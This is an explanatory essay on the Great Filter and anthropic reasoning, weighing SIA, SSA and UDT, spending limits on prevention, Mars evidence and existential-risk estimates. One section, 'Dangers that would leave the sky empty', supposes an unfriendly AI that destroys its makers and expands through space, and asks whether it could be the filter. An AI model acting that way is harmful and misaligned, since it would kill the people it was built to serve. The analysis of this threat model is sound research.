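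There is more than one way to care about your own civilisation, so Hanson, who had told Dai that his values were "less than universal", may not be stuck with the limit of 45 even if he doesn't rely on SIA. Armstrong separates two kinds of selfishness in the Sleeping Beauty problem: caring about whichever copy turns out to be you, and caring about one particular copy while being indifferent to worlds where it doesn't exist.

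The 2015 model doesn't include this distinction, but it matters there too. Suppose there are nine planets, all of which reach our stage if the filter is late, but only one of which, picked at random, reaches it if the filter is early. Someone who cares specifically about the Earth gives the early-filter cost a ninth of its full weight, because the Earth has only a one in nine chance of being that planet. They should pay if 90 − C is greater than C/9, so the limit is again 81. Hanson could therefore reach this figure without caring about aliens, if he were willing to choose as though he didn't yet know that the Earth would get this far.

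Most supporters of UDT think nobody should count the other civilisations twice. A total utilitarian might do so by using SIA to raise the probability of a late filter to 9/10 and then also multiplying the benefits by nine. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends doing both, on the grounds that the probability of a world is separate from the number of people one's choice affects there. Counting twice raises the limit to BpΩ²/(Ω² + 1), or about 89.

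| What the decision-maker cares about | Probability of a late filter | Limit on C | Limit in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whichever civilisation is theirs | 1/2 | Bp/2 | 45 |
| The Earth in particular, judged in advance | 1/2 | BpΩ/(Ω + 1) | 81 |
| All civilisations, with linked decisions | 1/2 | BpΩ/(Ω + 1) | 81 |
| All civilisations, with linked decisions and SIA | Ω/(Ω + 1) | BpΩ²/(Ω² + 1) | about 89 |

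### If resources are worth more when the filter is early

Armstrong assumed that C is the same loss in both kinds of world. A reader of *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* had already questioned this in 2010, because a civilisation that has passed an early filter may go on to control a larger share of the universe's resources. Armstrong's formula can be extended to allow for that. Suppose that whatever we spend on prevention would otherwise have done k times as much good in the early-filter world as in the late-filter one. The total utilitarian's limit becomes

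C < BpΩ/(Ω + k).

When k = 1, the formula gives Armstrong's result. When k = Ω, the limit falls back to Bp/2, and the total utilitarian should spend no more than someone who cares only about their own civilisation. With the earlier numbers, k = 9 lowers the limit from 81 to 45, and k = 81 lowers it to 9.

The right value of k depends on what the money would otherwise buy. If the alternative is better schools or hospitals for people alive now, k is probably close to 1. If the alternative is a better start for a civilisation that will settle the galaxy, k may be close to Ω. In Grace's model one planet colonises space wherever the filter lies, so with a late filter only one of the Ω civilisations at our stage would ever use that better start. Dai's argument for spending more is therefore strongest when prevention competes with present needs, and it can fail when prevention competes with other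 long-term projects.

### If nearly every civilisation fails

The limits so far assume that paying C removes the whole danger. If it removes only a share s, each limit must be multiplied by s. The size of s can matter more than the choice between SIA and UDT. If the two kinds of filter are equally likely beforehand and k = 1, counting every civilisation at most doubles the limit, from Bp/2 to Bp, but a small s can cut it by a factor of a million.

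The reader who raised the point about resources gave a good reason to expect s to be small. In answer to Hanson's enthusiasm for refuges in *Very Bad News*, he argued that if refuges worked, some civilisations would already have built them and colonised the universe. He also wondered why learning that prevention hardly ever works should make us invest more in it. In the model, a severe late filter raises Ω and lowers s, and the fall in s can easily matter more. Refuges may still be worth building against disasters that stop only some civilisations, but a filter that stops nearly all civilisations must also stop nearly all of those that build refuges.

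Carl Shulman made this into a general argument in *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012). He began with an old story that philosophers use as a puzzle about decisions. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death is surprised to see him there and says he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death had already planned to meet him, and Death finds him there the next day. Whatever plan the man adopts, his adopting it is evidence that it will fail. Shulman argued that a late filter puts us in a similar position. If almost every civilisation like ours fails, then civilisations almost never adopt a plan that works, so our adopting a plan is strong evidence that it won't work.

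This argument is stronger the more common the plan is. If one civilisation in a billion survives and one in ten adopts a certain plan, the plan can't succeed for more than one in 100 million of those that adopt it. It could have an even chance of working only if no more than two civilisations in a billion adopted it. Unlike the man in the story, we aren't facing a being that foresees our choice. Our decision doesn't make the plan fail, but the failure of others who probably tried it is evidence of how good it is.

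Shulman allowed two exceptions. First, a plan might work if it looked very good on its merits and we could be very confident that hardly anyone else had adopted it or anything as good, perhaps because a bizarre fluke had made it possible. Knowing about the Great Filter doesn't make us unusual enough, since many other civilisations would presumably work it out too. Second, a plan might improve our chances but leave us almost certain to fail. If it raised them from one in a billion to one in a million, s would be about one in a million, and the plan would be worthwhile only if survival were worth at least about a million times what we gave up for it.

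Shulman's argument can be reconciled with Dai's. Dai wants us to choose as if for many civilisations at once. If most civilisations made the same choice and it worked, there would be no late filter, but Dai needs only that more civilisations share our choice if the filter is late than if it is early, and these can be a tiny fraction of the total. If a late filter allows 10^18 civilisations to reach our stage and one in a billion shares our choice, a billion civilisations are choosing with us. Dai's case for spending is therefore strongest for plans that few civilisations would think of or be able to carry out, and refuges don't look like one of those.

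## What a late filter does to existential-risk estimates, 2010 to 2026

Armstrong's spending limits assumed even odds of an early or a late filter. Someone who uses anthropic probabilities won't accept even odds, so they should also revise their estimate of humanity's chances of survival. The size of the revision depends on how uncertain they were initially, and the revision doesn't apply to every danger.

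### Grace's thesis

Later in 2010, Grace finished her undergraduate thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*. It compares SIA and SSA with a third rule, full non-indexical conditioning, which weights each possible world by the chance that someone in it has exactly your experiences. A world with more civilisations at our stage is more likely to contain such a person, so this rule, like SIA, generally implies that the filter is probably late.

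SSA instead uses the share of observers at our stage within a chosen class. A filter between us and later members of the class reduces their number, which raises our share. An early filter leaves many creatures stuck at earlier stages, which lowers our share if the class includes them.

Grace's three worlds from March show how much the choice of reference class matters. If the class includes all three stages, the share of the population at our stage is 1/3, 1/5 and 3/7 in the three worlds, and the probability of the late-filter world rises from 33 to 45 per cent, compared with 60 per cent under SIA. If the class includes only civilisations at our stage, the share is 1 in every world and the probability stays at 33 per cent.

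Grace concluded that we must consider human extinction more likely than we did if we are confident that one of the three rules is correct. That goes a little too far, since SSA gives different results with some parameters. The conclusion also gives no reason for alarm to people like Dai, who don't use anthropic probabilities.

Hanson took the thesis as further bad news, but he noted that the varying sizes of past wars and pandemics suggested one that killed everybody was very unlikely. He wondered what could go so badly wrong in future if nothing similar had gone wrong on a smaller scale before. He still guessed, as he had before the thesis, that most of the filter was in the past.

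### The size of the shift

Without SIA, the empty sky is only weak evidence of danger ahead. In *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, a post based on interviews with Carl Shulman, Xu cites research by Anders Sandberg and colleagues suggesting that estimates of how often life begins are uncertain by more than 200 orders of magnitude. Over much of that range, we would be alone even if no danger lay ahead.

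SIA changes this drastically. In Xu's example, p is the chance that a star produces a civilisation like ours, q is the chance that such a civilisation expands, and the two multiply to 10^-10. Before any anthropic reasoning, p is equally likely to fall in each factor of ten between 10^-10 and 1. SIA then multiplies the weight of each value by p, because the number of civilisations at our stage is proportional to p. The top factor of ten, from 0.1 to 1, started with a tenth of the probability and now has

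(1 − 0.1)/(1 − 10^-10) ≈ 90 per cent.

If p is in that range, q is no more than one in a billion. Averaged over the whole range, our chance of expanding falls from about 4 per cent to about two in a billion.

Even a strong prior against a large late filter may not help much. Grace imagined someone who sees a one-in-a-billion chance that half of the filter, measured in factors of ten, lies ahead, and who otherwise expects a future filter of at most one factor of ten. With Hanson's total filter of 10^22, the past filter is 10^11 if half lies ahead and at least 10^21 otherwise. The second case leaves at least ten billion times fewer civilisations at our stage, so SIA turns odds of a billion to one against the large late filter into odds of at least ten to one in its favour.

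These examples fix the size of the whole filter in advance. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, got a similar result without doing so. In their model, civilisations like ours appear at random at a rate γ. A fraction q of them spread between galaxies at speed v, filling all the space they reach. We are in a region that nobody has filled, and the number of civilisations in that position is proportional to

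γ × e^(−γqv³s),

where the exponential is the share of space still empty and s is a constant that reflects the history of planet formation. They treat every factor of ten in γ as equally likely, over a very wide range. Summing over that range leaves 1/(qv³s), so SIA divides the prior probability of each value of q by q itself. Someone torn equally between q = 1/2 and q = 1/1,000 should end up favouring the lower value by 500 to 1.

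A low q might just mean that civilisations prefer to stay at home. But if q is the product of two independent chances, surviving until starships are available and then choosing to use them, SIA divides the prior for each chance in the same way and so lowers both. Olson and Ord conclude that SIA raises estimates of every independent existential risk that all civilisations at our stage must face.

A late filter doesn't increase all risk estimates equally, however. If astronomers already know that our chance of surviving asteroids is between 99.9 and 100 per cent, dividing by that chance barely changes the estimate. Our chance of surviving technologies that nobody has invented yet could be almost anything, so our estimate of it can fall a long way.

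The model also gives us a rare way to test SIA. It divides the prior for top speed, v, by v³, so someone who thinks top speeds of 10 and 90 per cent of the speed of light equally likely should become 99.9 per cent sure of the slower one. Signs that very fast spacecraft are practical would therefore count against SIA or the rest of the model, and so against the pessimistic estimate of q. A survey that finds no expanding civilisations would not change the estimate of q. Only our own successful expansion would restore the original estimate, which would be too late for it to be useful.

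### Simulated observers

Xu and Shulman object that these calculations leave out most of the observers who might be in our position. A civilisation that had spread between galaxies could run computer simulations of earlier civilisations, and the people in them would see what we see. If it produced a trillion times as many such people per galaxy as would arise naturally in a late-filter world, SIA would favour expansion with simulations over a late filter by a trillion to one.

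The number of simulations is highest when expanding civilisations are common enough to use nearly all the available resources. Beyond that point, the number of civilisations that fail makes little difference. On this view, SIA implies that we are probably simulated and has few implications for late filters in the unsimulated world.

A reply on LessWrong separated two possibilities. If we are not simulated, the simulated people drop out of the count and Grace's argument applies in full. If we are simulated, we probably still won't reach the stars, because simulating a whole galactic civilisation takes far more computation than simulating an early one. The objection therefore changes the likely reason we fail to reach the stars more than it changes our chance of reaching them. Someone who thinks our choices have much larger effects if we are not simulated may also have good reason to plan for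 that case, in which a late filter is as likely as it was before the objection.

In 2022 Tristan Cook built a more detailed model that treated the number of hard steps, the lifetimes of habitable planets and the speed of expansion as uncertain. Without simulations, SIA again favoured a low chance of expansion. In the world that best fitted the evidence, about 2.5 per cent of civilisations like ours expanded, though Cook's prior excluded anything below 1 per cent. When he added simulations, SIA no longer implied a late filter for unsimulated civilisations. With or without simulations, SIA made other expanding civilisations almost certain, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe was at most about 0.2 per cent. Under SSA, that chance was between 64 and 95 per cent, depending on the prior and the choice of reference class.

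### If others will settle the universe anyway

In 2019, Lukas Finnveden asked how much of the universe other civilisations would take. SIA raises the estimated number of expanding civilisations to near the highest that is consistent with none having reached us. Finnveden found that if probes travel at 80 per cent of the speed of light, other civilisations will on average already hold 95 per cent of the universe within our reach when our probes arrive. If humanity died out, others would eventually settle 64 per cent of the remaining 5 per cent, leaving less than 2 per cent of the reachable universe empty for ever.

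Finnveden's estimate that other civilisations would settle 64 per cent of the space we leave affects how much would be lost through extinction, not how likely extinction is. For someone who values those civilisations as highly as ours, preventing human extinction is only 36 per cent as valuable as it would be if nobody else settled that space. Someone who expects those civilisations to do more harm than good should value prevention more than before. The estimate stayed between roughly 50 and 80 per cent when Finnveden changed the assumptions.

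Finnveden left out late filters that stop more than 99 in 100 civilisations. He argued that, for a total utilitarian who cares mainly about the far future, each civilisation's smaller chance of shaping that future roughly cancels out the larger number of civilisations that share our choice, as when k = Ω in the extension of Armstrong's formula. Such a utilitarian can therefore use ordinary, non-anthropic probabilities to decide what to work on.

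### Dangers that would leave the sky empty

In November 2010, Grace returned to the point that an artificial intelligence which destroyed its makers and spread through space would be visible, and so can't be part of a late filter.

Gregory Lewis also concluded, in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI stands for unfriendly AI), that the more confident you are that the filter lies ahead, the less you should think that expanding AI is the main danger. If you are confident that expanding AI is the main danger, he argued, you should think that few civilisations get as far as ours.

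Suppose you assign a 40 per cent chance to humanity's descendants expanding, 10 per cent to an AI replacing them and expanding, and 50 per cent to neither. If SIA cuts the total chance of expansion from 50 to 0.1 per cent and keeps the ratio the same, the first two figures become 0.08 and 0.02 per cent. Both our chance of success and the risk from an expanding AI fall 500-fold.

One reader objected that an AI might expand too fast for anyone to see it coming. At 99.9 per cent of the speed of light, it would cross the galaxy only about a hundred years behind the light from its departure. Another commenter answered that being overrun would have prevented us from observing an empty sky, just as a visible approach would have. If such AIs were common, most civilisations that saw an empty sky would have arisen much earlier than ours.

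A better objection is that some AIs might not expand, because the resources of one solar system could satisfy their goals. Interstellar travel might also be impossible, in which case an AI could kill its makers and still be unable to leave their solar system. So the argument applies only to AIs that can and would expand, and it doesn't show that even those are safe. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* acknowledges that intelligent life might be almost impossibly rare and still have only a one in ten chance of surviving the arrival of advanced AI.

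Other candidates for a late filter better fit the absence of visible alien civilisations. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes that intelligent species depopulate because they escape their predators, invent contraception and choose to have fewer children. He expects the human population to peak this century and collapse within 500 years. But a filter has to stop virtually every civilisation, and a single lasting minority with large families could be enough for a civilisation to survive.

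*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) places the filter at the step from industry on one planet to AI-run industry that extends itself through space. A civilisation that never took this step might lose much of its potential, but it need not die out, so learning that the filter lies there would tell us little about extinction risk.

### What a Martian fossil would change

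Some invented numbers show why Bostrom feared finding life on Mars. Suppose that early and late filters are equally likely. If the filter is early, the chance that life arose independently on Mars is 0.1 per cent, and our own chance of expanding into space is 50 per cent. If it is late, those chances are 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Before anyone looks for life on Mars, our overall chance of expanding is the average of 50 and 0.1 per cent, or about 25 per cent.

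A discovery of independent life is a hundred times likelier if the filter is late, so the odds become 100 to 1 and our chance falls to

(50 + 100 × 0.1)/101 ≈ 0.6 per cent.

Now take someone who has already used SIA and weights late-filter worlds 999 to 1.

| What we learn about Mars | Our chance of expanding, from even odds | Our chance, from odds of 999 to 1 for a late filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 25% | 0.15% |
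| Life arose there independently | 0.6% | 0.10% |
| Life never arose there | 26% | 0.16% |

The fossil is terrible news only for someone who had rejected SIA or never considered it. For anyone who accepted Grace's argument, most of the bad news came in March 2010. Finding no life on Mars wouldn't comfort either of them much, because that result is likely whether the filter is early or late.

After the discovery, someone who doesn't use SIA and cares only about their own civilisation would be willing to spend almost twice as much on prevention, because their probability of a late filter would rise from 50 to 99 per cent. A total utilitarian who uses ADT and thinks a late filter would mean 999 civilisations at our stage would already have been willing to pay 99.9 per cent of the most that prevention could be worth.

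The evidence from Mars has grown but is still ambiguous. Space Daily describes the Cheyava Falls sample as combining signs of ancient water and organic carbon with chemical reactions that could have fed microbes. *NASA Mars rover finds record-breaking trove of organic molecules* (Thompson, June 2026) reported that Perseverance's data confirmed macromolecular carbon (carbon in large molecules) at the Bright Angel rock formation. The rover made hundreds of detections in two mudstones, and they are the most robust yet in Jezero crater, according to *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?* (Gohd, 2026).

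As Inyama notes, ordinary chemistry could also have made this carbon, so it is much weaker evidence than a fossil. If such a find is twice as likely on a planet that once had life, it lowers the 25 per cent in the example only to 24.

### How hard were the earlier steps?

Biologists can also look for the filter in Earth's history. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter inferred that intelligent life is rare from the time humans took to appear, which was about half of the Sun's lifetime. If evolution normally took much less time, we should have appeared sooner, and it would be a strange coincidence if it normally took about as long as the Sun lasts. Carter concluded that it normally takes far longer, and that we are one of the rare successes.

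Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, offer another explanation for the timing. Complex cells, animals and humans may each have been unable to evolve until the Earth's surface became suitable for them, and needed little luck after that. A step that seems to have happened only once need not be improbable, since other lineages may have taken it and died out. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative and don't claim to have refuted Carter.

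If they are right and a Great Filter exists, more of it must lie ahead. But they also report that most scientists who search for alien signals don't find the silence puzzling, because the searches have covered so little so far. Someone who agrees could accept that the early steps were easy without expecting a late filter. Hanson, however, relied on the absence of any visible settlement, which is stronger evidence for a filter than the failure to detect signals.

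Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that two past steps, the genetic code and symbolic language, were very hard. A code is useless without something to read it. In living cells, the genes specify the machinery that reads them, so the code and its reader had to develop together. Their mathematical analysis suggests that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads through such a step, though they present the link to the Great Filter as a conjecture. Since humanity has taken both steps, their view favours an early filter. Dougan, who proposed depopulation as a late filter, is a co-author.

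Someone who relies on SIA would need very strong biological evidence to be reassured. If they started with odds of 999 to 1 for a late filter, evidence that favoured hard early steps by 100 to 1 would only reduce those odds to about 10 to 1. Critics of SIA see this as a fault in the rule, as they do with its answer to Bostrom's puzzle about the two physical theories.

### Estimates for this century

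The best-known published estimates of existential risk include no explicit adjustment for the filter. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six, after considering natural and man-made dangers separately. In a large 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on other questions, gave it 1 per cent. Ord's later paper with Olson gives a rule for adjusting such figures but doesn't include an adjusted estimate.

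The adjustment would be hard to make, because a late filter only has to act before a civilisation becomes visible, which could take much longer than a century. Suppose our chance of ever expanding is one in a thousand and every failure is a catastrophe. If the danger is spread evenly over ten centuries, the risk in each century is about 50 per cent. If it is spread over a hundred, the risk in each is about 7 per cent. SIA doesn't determine how long the dangerous period lasts, or how many of the failures are catastrophes.
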